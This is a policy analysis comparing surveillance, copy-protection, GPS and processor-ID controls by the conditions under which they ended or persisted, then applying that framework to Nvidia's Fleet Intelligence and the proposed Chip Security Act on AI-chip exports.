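The film lock also gave no shop the power that FairPlay gave Apple. A DVD from any shop played on any licensed manufacturer's player, so studios could insist on the lock without making their customers dependent on one retailer. The lock did inconvenience buyers, for example when a disc bought abroad would not play at home. Streaming reduces that complaint because subscribers do not expect to keep a file.

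A lock that eventually fails may still be worth having. Volckmann found that copy protection on games provided most of its value in the weeks after release. Films probably earn much of their money early too, so studios could reasonably accept a lock that only delays copying. But his figures come from games and do not show that film locks earn back their cost.

American law generally bans breaking digital locks, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can allow exemptions, such as one for teachers who need clips from films. Each exemption expires unless the Librarian renews it, while the ban has no end date, so the expiry dates help keep the control in place.

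### Section 215 and Section 702

Congress passed Section 702, another part of FISA, in 2008. It let the government collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad, with the help of American companies, without a separate court order for each target. Once a year the FISA court approved the procedures, and the government then sent companies directives to cooperate. Like Section 215, it appeared in Snowden's disclosures and had a sunset clause.

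Congress renewed the programme for long periods in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and sometimes passed a short extension while members argued, including one in the annual defence law of December 2023. The programme was much more valuable to its users than the collection of call records. It had nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), whereas the call-records programme had 11 in 2018. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). That figure comes from the agencies that want the power and does not show what they could have learned in other ways. But even critics in Congress called the programme useful, and nobody said so with much conviction about the call records.

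The main dispute is about Americans whose messages the agencies collect because they are in touch with a foreign target. Reformers want officials to get a warrant before searching for those messages. In 2024 an amendment to require one failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). Congress made 56 other changes to the law that year. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reported that two years later, supporters and critics disagreed about what the published numbers showed.

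The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The House failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal, so Congress extended the law by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). On 30 April it passed a second extension, until 12 June. The House had also approved a renewal until April 2029, but had attached a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve, and on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. Negotiations stopped after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, who had no intelligence background, as temporary head of ODNI. *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (Shutt, 2026) reported that this was the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed a deadline for this power.

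The surveillance continued after the expiry repealed Section 702. A transition rule keeps every existing order and directive in force until its own end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). In March, the FISA court had reportedly approved another year of collection, which ends on 17 March 2027 according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Companies are still protected from lawsuits, and they risk a fine of $250,000 a day if they refuse to cooperate. In 2008, the FISA court ruled that directives issued under an earlier law with a similar rule stayed binding after that law expired.

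In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse of Section 702 had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). The program has survived only provisionally, because collection now depends on a court order instead of a statute in force.

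If Congress does nothing, Section 702 will end more completely than Section 215 did. The court still issues a few orders a year under Section 215's savings clause, which has no end date, while the last Section 702 directives should run out within a year of the court's approval. The government would then generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent.

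That outcome looks unlikely. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to add a renewal to the defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects any later renewal to be very different, which suggests tighter limits more than an end to the programme. Senator Dick Durbin doubted that Congress could renew the law in 2026 at all. In June the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. President George W. Bush used an executive order to keep export controls running after their statute expired.

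### The GPS error and the limits in receivers

In 2000 Clinton ended the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, but a different control stayed inside civilian receivers. Many stop reporting a position above a set speed or altitude, traditionally 1,000 knots (about 515 metres a second) or 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres). To stop people from guiding ballistic missiles with shop-bought receivers, governments required a licence to export receivers that worked beyond those thresholds. Most manufacturers avoided the licence by building in a limit.

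Engineers often call these the CoCom limits, after a committee through which Western governments restricted exports to communist countries. The committee closed in 1994, but the limits stayed. Their main international basis is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that has coordinated export rules since 1987 to slow the spread of missiles.

Hardly anyone notices the limits. An airliner flies at about 490 knots and 12 kilometres up, well below the thresholds of 1,000 knots and 18 kilometres. The limits affect people who fly amateur rockets or high-altitude balloons, or build small satellites. The old American rule covered receivers that worked above both thresholds at once, but some manufacturers programmed theirs to stop at either one. A slowly rising balloon can therefore lose its position at 18 kilometres, and balloonists have learned which receivers avoid this problem.

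Governments have adjusted the limits but kept them. The regime's current entry for receivers on aircraft is looser, with a speed threshold of 600 metres a second and no altitude threshold, but many receivers still have the older thresholds.

American troops suffered from the deliberate error in 1990 because they were carrying civilian receivers. The receiver limits would not have affected them, since ground troops never reach 1,000 knots, and military receivers do not need the limits. The error made the signal worse for everybody, while the receiver limits restrict only a few people, whose interests governments can easily ignore. Manufacturers pay almost nothing to include them. A state with skilled engineers can build its own receiver, so the limits probably delay determined missile programmes more than they prevent them, but nobody has published a good measure of their effect.

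### Serial numbers in PC and server processors

Intel left the serial number out of the Pentium 4 in 2000, but about 13 years later it put a readable number, the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), into its Xeon server processors. AMD's server processors have one too. The factory sets the number permanently by blowing tiny fuses on the chip, according to Lenovo Press. The number can be traced to a particular factory and production run, which helps in diagnosing defects, according to Phoronix's *Convenient Intel PPIN Reporting To Come With Linux 5.18*. Intel engineer Tony Luck (2022) noted in *PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number) updates* that Intel had included it in nine generations of processor by January 2022.

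Intel designed this number more cautiously than the one in the Pentium III. Any program could read the old number, but only privileged software, such as the operating system, can read the PPIN. In its manual, Intel advises that firmware should let the user choose whether to turn the PPIN on, and that software should block further access after reading it.

In practice, the number has become less restricted than the manual describes. Linux, the operating system on most servers, switches it on at startup unless the firmware has locked it off. On some Lenovo servers the setting is hidden and the number is on by default. Until 2022 the number generally appeared only in the log of a hardware fault. Luck then added a way to read it at any time because he thought a hidden inventory number was "user hostile". According to Lenovo's *Intel PPIN*, customers must also supply the number to use Intel On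 Demand, a scheme for paying to activate features already in a processor.

This spread to new uses resembles what privacy groups had feared from the Pentium III, but it caused no comparable protest. The buyers are different. A company with 10,000 identical processors can use the number to find the one that keeps failing, while a home user in 1999 gained little from a number that mainly let websites and software companies recognise the PC. The server number is also a weak control, since it restricts nothing unless someone builds a check that uses it, as Intel has now done for its paid features.

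### Ten cases against six conditions

The table below describes each removed control as it was when its sponsor ended it or it lapsed, and each remaining control as of November 2026. The first five rows are the removed controls.

| Case | Whoever can end it bears the cost | Buyers have an alternative | Purpose gone or met otherwise | Ends unless renewed | Evidence of little value | Cheap to switch off |
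|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| DRM on purchased songs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Section 215 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate GPS error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Pentium III serial number | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |
| CALEA | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | No | Yes |
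| Copy protection on films | No | No | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Section 702 | No | Doubtful | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPS receiver limits | No | Doubtful | No | No | No | Yes |
| Server-processor number | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Thirteen entries could reasonably go either way:

| Case | Condition | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Purpose | Police seldom met encryption in the 1990s, but the FBI still wanted access. |
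| Clipper chip | Evidence | Experts published flaws and risks, while the figures on wiretaps came later. |
| DRM on purchased songs | Evidence | Jobs published telling figures, but Apple had an interest in them. |
| Section 215 | Cost | The NSA paid for the call-records programme, but Congress bore no cost from the wider power. |
| Section 215 | Alternative | Callers could move to messaging apps, but no telephone company could opt out. |
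| Deliberate GPS error | Renewal | The president had to review it yearly from 2000, but it would have continued by default. |
| Pentium III serial number | Alternative | AMD had caught up by 2000, but Intel never gave this as a reason. |
| Pentium III serial number | Purpose | Intel said newer technologies did the job, but they predated the number. |
| CALEA | Cost | Hackers harmed the government through the carriers, perhaps without using the wiretap functions. |
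| CALEA | Alternative | Encrypted apps are widely available, but all telephone carriers must comply. |
| Copy protection on films | Evidence | Pirated copies are common, but the locks may still protect early sales. |
| Section 702 | Alternative | Foreigners can use services outside the United States, but the people they write to may not. |
| GPS receiver limits | Alternative | Some receivers apply the limits more loosely than others. |

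The two groups differ most in whether the control hurt the party that could end it. It clearly did in four of the five removals. The government was paying for unused Clipper chips and empty key vaults, the labels were losing bargaining power to Apple, the Pentagon was hampering its own troops, and Intel was annoying customers. None of the five controls that stayed clearly hurts the party that could end it. They burden carriers' customers, film buyers, foreigners and balloonists, and the server number burdens almost nobody.

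Buyers had an alternative in three of the cases where the control was removed, and in none of the surviving cases is it clear that they did. Alternatives work partly by changing the cost of keeping the control. Amazon's unprotected songs hurt the labels only because Apple's shop didn't have such songs, and differential GPS made the Pentagon's deliberate error less useful as well as less annoying. The condition hardly applies to the government programmes, since people do not buy surveillance.

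In two of the removals, and possibly two more, the control's purpose had disappeared or something else served it, which was true of none of the controls that stayed. Low-value evidence follows a similar pattern. These conditions are harder to judge than they look, because sponsors announce that a purpose has been met when they already want to stop. Intel's remark about smartcards is an example.

One control that was removed and one that stayed had renewal dates. The controls in both groups were easy to remove, so ease of removal doesn't distinguish them. A film studio could leave the scrambling off its next disc, and a manufacturer could lift the altitude limit in a receiver with a small software change, but neither has a reason to.

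### Is any condition necessary or sufficient?

Few if any of the six conditions are necessary or sufficient for a control to end. For nearly every one, the cases include a control that ended without meeting it and a control that met it but stayed in place.

A control can be removed even when removing it takes a lot of work, as when EA's engineers spent more than six months on an offline mode for SimCity. It can also be removed while its purpose remains, as music DRM was while piracy was flourishing. Most of the removed controls had no expiry date, so removal doesn't depend on having one. The Pentium III serial number was removed without published evidence that it was useless, and the NSA's collection of telephone records ended even though the people affected had no similar telephone service to switch to.

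A burden on the people in charge of a control comes closest to being a necessary condition for its removal, and this also fits the removals outside the five pairs. Ubisoft's check annoyed its customers, and Nvidia's mining limit had begun to hurt its own sales. The exception is the wider power under Section 215, which lapsed because of a deadlock although it did not burden Congress. This shows that a deadline can remove a control even when nobody in charge finds it burdensome.

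The burden a control imposes is not enough to get it removed, at least not quickly. The Pentagon restored the deliberate GPS error after the Gulf War and kept it for nearly nine more years. The end of a control's purpose is not enough by itself either. Web servers kept export ciphers long after the rules behind them had gone, because the ciphers caused operators no trouble until researchers published an attack.

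The conditions may contribute to removal in different ways. Cost gives somebody a motive to remove a control, while a substitute or a published review makes it safer to act on that motive. An expiry date matters most when nobody has a strong motive to remove or keep the control, or when its supporters cannot agree on terms. The pairs are consistent with this explanation, but they were not chosen in a way that could confirm it.

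### Why ten cases cannot settle it

The five removed controls were chosen because they were removed. Choosing cases by outcome is a standard way to learn what removals look like, but it gives poor evidence of what causes them. Comparing them with controls that stayed helps, but those were hand-picked as matches, not sampled from all the controls that stayed, so different matches could change the result. For example, the Pentium III serial number could have been paired with phone locks that deter thieves, which users actively want.

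The conditions also come from the same removals that the table uses to test them, so they were almost certain to fit the first five rows. Only the rows for surviving controls could have contradicted them. The claim about cost also risks being circular, because once a sponsor has ended a control, it is easy to look back and find a cost that must have persuaded it. The claim is informative only where the cost was visible beforehand, as it was when the Pentagon switched off its deliberate GPS error to fight Iraq.

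Small numbers make the pattern fragile. Four of the ten cases clearly meet the cost condition, and all four are removals. If chance alone distributed four such entries among ten cases, they would all fall on the five removals once in 42 times:

5 ways ÷ 210 ways ≈ 0.024

If CALEA's doubtful entry counts as a yes, the split becomes four removals and one survivor. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in ten (26 ÷ 252). With six conditions tested, at least one was fairly likely to look impressive by luck.

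Several causes also coincided in the GPS case. When Clinton ended the deliberate error, the Pentagon had a substitute, an independent study had recommended the change, civilian demand was high, and Europe was considering a rival system. The table records the first two and part of the third, but it cannot show whether any one cause would have been enough.

Whether a rule or agreement binds practically every supplier separates the groups almost as well as cost does, though it is not one of the six factors. Four of the controls that stayed rest on such a rule or agreement. CALEA covers all carriers, Section 702 directives compel the companies that receive them, export rules cover all makers of GPS receivers, and disc players need a licence that requires the lock. Among the removed controls, only Section 215 compelled companies in this way. Clipper was voluntary, each record label could act alone,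 Intel decided for itself, and the GPS signal had a single owner. Binding rules may keep controls in place directly, or they may do so by shifting the cost away from the party that can end the control. Ten cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Mixing companies with governments makes this worse, because similar entries in the cost column, such as those for Intel and the NSA, describe very different pressures. A company that keeps an unpopular control can lose customers within a quarter, but members of Congress rarely lose their seats for voting for surveillance.

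The controls that stayed could also still be removed. In 1999, the GPS error would have been among the controls that stayed, and in April 2027, Section 702 may be among those that ended.

### How often do controls end?

Even a condition that separated the groups reliably would not give the chance that a particular control will end. That depends on how common removal is. Let *r* be the share of all controls that end, *a* the share of ended controls that meet a condition, and *b* the share of survivors that meet it. Then:

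chance of removal, given the condition = (*r* × *a*) ÷ (*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, as in the cost column if CALEA counts as a yes. If half of all controls end, a control that meets the condition has an 80 per cent chance of ending. If only one in twenty ends, the chance is about 17 per cent. The table sets *r* at one half by including five controls of each kind, but nobody knows the true figure because there seems to be no register of technical controls.

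The closest available counts are of laws and agencies. Well over half of the US agencies that Lewis counted had ended, but national emergencies end less often than their yearly expiry dates suggest. Presidents have declared roughly ninety under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and about half are still in force. On average, about one has ended each year, so an emergency in force today has perhaps a few per cent chance of ending in the next year.

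Some of those endings were also in name only. Before 2001, presidents declared a series of emergencies over lapses in the same export-control law, ending one and later declaring another, while the restrictions on exporters continued throughout.

Liu lists nine expiry dates for the surveillance powers in Section 215 between 2005 and 2020. Congress renewed them on time for seven of those dates, a day late for one, and never after the last. Section 702, which also authorizes surveillance, had eight expiry dates between 2012 and June 2026, including those set by short extensions, and Congress renewed it on time for the first seven. That makes 14 on-time renewals out of 17. The dates are not independent, since a five-week extension creates a new deadline in the same debate. They still suggest that an expiry date on its own usually leads to renewal, and that Congress uses the approaching deadline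 to change the terms.

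## What controls are being placed on AI chips, and who could end them?

The controls that Nvidia and Congress are placing on AI chips have no expiry date. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions through companies in other countries. Officials who approve a sale to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, want to know whether the chips are still there. By early December 2026, Nvidia was using a monitoring program, and leaders in Congress had agreed on a law, the Chip Security Act, that would require some check on advanced AI chips sold abroad.

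### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. A data centre's operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings of the GPUs' temperature, power use and faults to a service that Nvidia runs. In a May 2026 technical post, Nvidia wrote that the agent cannot change a server's settings and that its source code is public, so customers can check what it collects.

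The service can also check that a GPU is genuine. Once a day, or on request, the agent obtains measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, signed with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia compares them with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail. The check works on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the Hopper generation. Hopper includes the H200, the most advanced chip the Trump administration has let Nvidia sell to China.

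Nvidia judges a chip's location partly from the time it takes to communicate, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The principle resembles that of GPS. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time between a question and its answer sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

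If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. An operator can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided the answer came from that chip. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be busy. An Nvidia official quoted in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* claimed only that the company's technology was as accurate as other internet-based services.

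TechSpot reports that Nvidia cannot use the service to turn off a GPU, even one that appears in a forbidden country. A smuggler would probably delete the software agent, so the most useful warning is likely to be that a chip has stopped reporting. Somebody would then have to visit the data centre to find out why.

Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence service as optional in December 2025, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out computing power) outside the United States to use it. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service is free and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites. Nvidia gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to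 TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small share of the chips in use, since Nvidia's cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands. The new requirement also does not cover American cloud companies' data centres abroad.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

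Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. On 28 June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a longer and looser version to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Senate text, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment, following a report to Congress at 210 days |
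| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Later additions | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Reviews | After two years, then yearly for three years | The same |
| End date | None | None |

Under the June text, an exported chip might carry no installed control, because the Commerce Department could accept periodic audits, or an American company's assurance that all its chips are accounted for, instead of location checks by software. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

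The two texts also differ on disabling chips. Cotton's bill directed the Commerce Department to study ways of altering the functions of illegally acquired chips. The June text drops that study and does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a lock that limits where a chip works, or a location check that needs a hardware change. It does not forbid these requirements either, and it leaves the department's other export powers intact.

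Some supporters of tighter controls think the newer version is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026) objected to the longer deadlines and to "periodic" inspections, which would let a dishonest operator move the evidence before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, was reading the version a House committee passed in March 2026, but her point about inspections also applies to the June text.

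The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. On 4 December, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, along with a bill to restrict chip sales to China and another on chipmaking equipment. The leaders had not yet released the final text, but people familiar with the talks told her that the bills had changed very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though its terms may differ from those of June.

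### Sponsors, chipmakers and China

The Act has support from both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip to carry a tag showing its destination country. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes this criticism. It is a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman who wants Congress to leave all three chip bills out of the defence bill.

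Nvidia has moved towards the sponsors' position. In an August 2025 Nvidia post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber opposed proposals for built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely without the owner's consent. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning and accepted only optional software under the user's control. Fleet Intelligence still has no kill switch, but it went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds in under a year, without an act of Congress.

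Nvidia changed its policy when it was politically weak. In 2025, with the White House's support, it had led the lobbying that removed an earlier chip-export measure from the defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia announced the new requirement three days before Huang testified to the Senate. Its support for tracking may weaken if the political pressure eases.

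China's government objected to location tracking before Nvidia offered any. In the summer of 2025, after the US lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks. The regulator demanded documents about a supposed backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. A press report reposted on the site aggregoctt quoted the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the claim.

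The regulator had a motive for raising doubts, since Chinese companies make competing chips. But even a false suspicion can reduce sales. Nvidia can truthfully say that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, because Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs. That distinction is unlikely to reassure a government that already distrusts the company.

### The six conditions applied to the chips

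Nvidia's requirement and the Act need separate entries, because a company can drop its own rule without asking Congress.

| Condition | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever can end it bears the cost | Doubtful | No |
| Buyers have an alternative | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Purpose gone or met otherwise | No | No |
| Ends unless renewed | No | No |
| Evidence of little value | No | No |
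| Cheap to switch off | Yes | Depends on the mechanism |

The Act's entries resemble those for the wiretap law CALEA and the limits in GPS receivers, both of which stayed in place. Like those controls, the Act would bind nearly every American supplier. Nvidia's requirement is less likely to last, but Nvidia will have little reason to drop it if the Act makes it keep something similar.

Most of the burden falls on foreign operators, who have to install the agent, keep it running and answer questions when a chip stops reporting. Nvidia pays to run the service and could lose customers who dislike it, but it also gains goodwill in Washington and perhaps easier export approvals. Congress would bear almost none of the burden. The checks would not affect the US government's own chips at home either, whereas the error the Pentagon deliberately added to the GPS signal hampered its own troops.

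Some companies burdened by the control may come to support it, because a seller who wins an export licence by promising to monitor its chips has a reason to defend the monitoring. The June text calls for the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that resells Nvidia's products and has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that he would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. He was more worried about a new rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia.

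Operators may also keep the agent for its other functions, such as warning them of overheating and failing chips. Nvidia quotes Lambda, an American cloud company, praising these warnings. Higgs expected people to learn to live with a control, and operators would also have a practical use for this one.

### Can buyers go elsewhere?

A neocloud that objects to Nvidia's requirement could instead buy AMD chips, which the requirement does not cover. The Act would narrow that choice because it would cover all American chips in the same export categories.

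A buyer could still turn to the Chinese company Huawei. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. Huawei sold those chips in China, so the figures do not show whether a company in Malaysia could buy as many or would find them as good as the controlled chips.

Foreign customers could also rent computing power in an American data centre, where the Act would not apply to the chips. That would suit some businesses, but not a government that wants its data kept at home or a neocloud whose business is owning GPUs. For most buyers these are partial alternatives, and all of them are harder than it was for music customers to buy the same song from Amazon.

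Chips already abroad are another gap. The June text applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a GPU that never changes hands would need no new mechanism. As operators replaced their equipment, the share of chips without the mechanism would shrink and the control would become harder to avoid.

### Could lost sales move Washington again?

Fear of losing foreign customers helped end key escrow in the 1990s, and chipmakers are now raising the same concern. A Townhall writer who voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export purposes says foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. He expects the chip bills to have a similar effect.

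In the defence law for 2013, Congress let the president take commercial satellites off the munitions list but kept the ban on exporting them to China, the restriction that mattered most to national security. An industry's lost sales can therefore get an export control relaxed through the same annual bill that created it, but in this case it took about 14 years.

The argument is weaker for location checks than for outright bans. Export rules gave customers in the 1990s weaker encryption, whereas a GPU with Fleet Intelligence does the same calculations as one without it. Huawei's growth followed American limits on what China could buy, so it is better evidence of the harm from refusing sales than of the harm from monitoring chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026, according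 to Eastland. Location checks mainly put sales in other countries at risk, and nobody has yet shown that buyers there are refusing monitored chips.

Chip makers are also less united than the opponents of key escrow were. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, now requires some customers to accept monitoring and says it will work with Congress on export limits. Its position could change quickly if its sales outside China fell because buyers distrusted the monitoring agent, since it measures sales every quarter.

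Under the June text, the Commerce secretary would assess foreign competitors' chips every year and could respond to such a loss by waiving any of the Act's requirements. The secretary would first have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips. The secretary would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. The text sets no time limit on a waiver and would not stop a later secretary from restoring the requirement.

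### Could the smuggling problem end?

Location checks would lose their purpose, as Nvidia's mining limit did, if Chinese companies could buy the chips lawfully or no longer wanted them.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the US administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Two months later Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

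These permissions covered chips at least a generation behind the best. As long as selling the newest chips to China is illegal, smugglers can profit from them. One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would put that ban into law. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one on the most advanced chips. If the shorter ban passed and later ended, the location checks would continue, because the Chip Security Act has no matching end date.

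Chinese companies could also lose interest in smuggling if Huawei's chips became good enough or if the companies could rent American chips abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such renting. TecnoAndroid points out that the rule also exposed a limit of Fleet Intelligence, because knowing where a GPU is does not reveal who is using it.

Officials might therefore look for new uses for the system before its old purpose disappears. The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and would have it examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use". A system for finding stolen or smuggled chips could become one for checking customers, much as server makers found new uses for the serial number in Intel's processors.

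### Reviews, and what they would publish

If the Act became law in December 2026, its reviews would be due each December from 2028 to 2031. The June text would require the Commerce Department to consider how to improve the mechanisms, but not whether to keep them. Clinton's order on the GPS error required the president to consider every year whether to keep the error.

The reviews could still produce useful evidence. The department would have to assess what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale, how they affect chip performance, and whether they create new security flaws. Its reports would have to be unclassified, though it could put sensitive parts in a classified annex. But the text does not require it to publish how many smuggled chips the mechanisms had detected.

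Even that number would be hard to interpret. If the checks found ten diverted chips in a year, they might have deterred thousands of thefts or missed thousands. A better test would compare chips that stopped reporting with what inspectors found when they visited. The June text would let the department require companies to report such failures to it, but not to the public. Nvidia's published count of 100,000 GPUs doesn't measure how well the service works.

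The privacy board's report on the NSA's call records program was damaging because it gave both the program's cost and the number of useful leads it produced. Nobody yet has a similar duty to report on chip monitoring.

### Software, silicon and remote limits

An operator can remove Fleet Intelligence with the same tools that installed it, though a foreign neocloud may then find it harder to buy from Nvidia. Nvidia could end its requirement by telling customers they no longer need the agent. Neither step would change the chips, which would keep the certificates that sign their measurements and help customers protect confidential data. Nvidia could therefore restore the monitoring with a download.

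A control built into the circuits would stay in every chip already sold, as Intel's serial number did, even after a government repealed the rule behind it. If it only reported the chip's location on request, the owner might not mind, provided that Nvidia or the government stopped sending requests. The danger would be that an attacker learns to use the forgotten function, as with weak export ciphers after 2000.

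Limits that could slow or disable a chip remain proposals. One design would make a chip work only while it held a valid digital licence, which the maker or a government would have to renew. A smuggled chip would stop when its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. That would be far more effective against smuggling than a software agent that the smuggler can delete.

Section 215 lapsed because Congress did not renew it. If nobody renewed the chips' licences, because the agency had closed or the maker had gone out of business, the chips would stop working. Buyers of copy-protected music faced the same problem when shops tried to shut down their servers. Even if Congress repealed the law requiring the licences, owners would still need whoever held the signing keys to unlock their chips.

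## Could the missing conditions be created on purpose?

Congress could write some of the missing conditions into a chip control from the start. The law could expire unless Congress renewed it, or require an independent evaluation, a yearly public decision to continue, or a promise to leave the mechanism out of later chips. Each of these measures helped end an earlier control, and each has a known weakness.

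### An expiry date

The weakness of an expiry date is that Congress usually renews the law. It met 14 of its 17 deadlines for renewing Sections 215 and 702, though it sometimes changed the terms. If a chip rule expired every three years, Congress would probably renegotiate its terms each time.

A power can lapse for reasons that have little to do with its merits. For example, the dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting intelligence chief helped block an extension of Section 702 on 11 June 2026, the day before the provision expired. Shortly after the failed votes, President Trump nominated Jay Clayton for the permanent post, but the House was already leaving for a recess. Common Dreams' *As Spying Renewal Stalls in Congress, Trump Pulls Plug on Pulte* quotes a reporter who thought an announcement that morning could have helped avoid the lapse. A dispute over a nominee could end a chip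 rule in the same way.

### A location rule with a three-year term

Suppose a law requires every advanced chip exported on or after 1 January 2028 to have a mechanism that reports its location, and the requirement expires on 31 December 2030. The legal duty would end without any action by Congress, but the control itself would continue until other people acted to end it.

| Part of the control | Who has to act to end it | What happens if nobody acts |
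|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on exporters | Nobody | It ends |
| Conditions in export licences | Commerce Department | They can continue under its other export powers |
| Nvidia's own requirement for foreign neoclouds | Nvidia | Customers must keep the monitoring agent |
| Agent on each server | The operator | It keeps reporting |
| Lock inside the chip, if the rule called for one | Whoever holds the signing keys | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
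| Records of locations and users | Commerce Department and companies | They stay on file |

The law could deal with most of these in advance. It could cancel the licence conditions on the expiry date, bar the department from reimposing a general location rule without a new vote, and set a date for deleting the records. The bar would need careful wording so that officials could still question a suspicious buyer. Nvidia could keep its own requirement unless Congress forbade it.

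A lock is harder to end. The maker could prepare a signed message that unlocks chips permanently and leave it with an outside custodian to publish when the control expires. If one message unlocked every chip, a single leak would end the control early. A separate message for each chip would limit the damage, but the custodian would hold a list almost as sensitive as the Clipper keys.

Alternatively, the chip could stop checking for a licence after a built-in date unless it received a signed extension. That would protect owners if the maker went bankrupt. But the chip would need a clock that the owner could not set forward. Owners would also have good reason to refuse the extension, just as miners could refuse a driver that restored Nvidia's limit. The maker could get them to accept it only by bundling it with an update they needed.

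### The Oversight Board since January 2025

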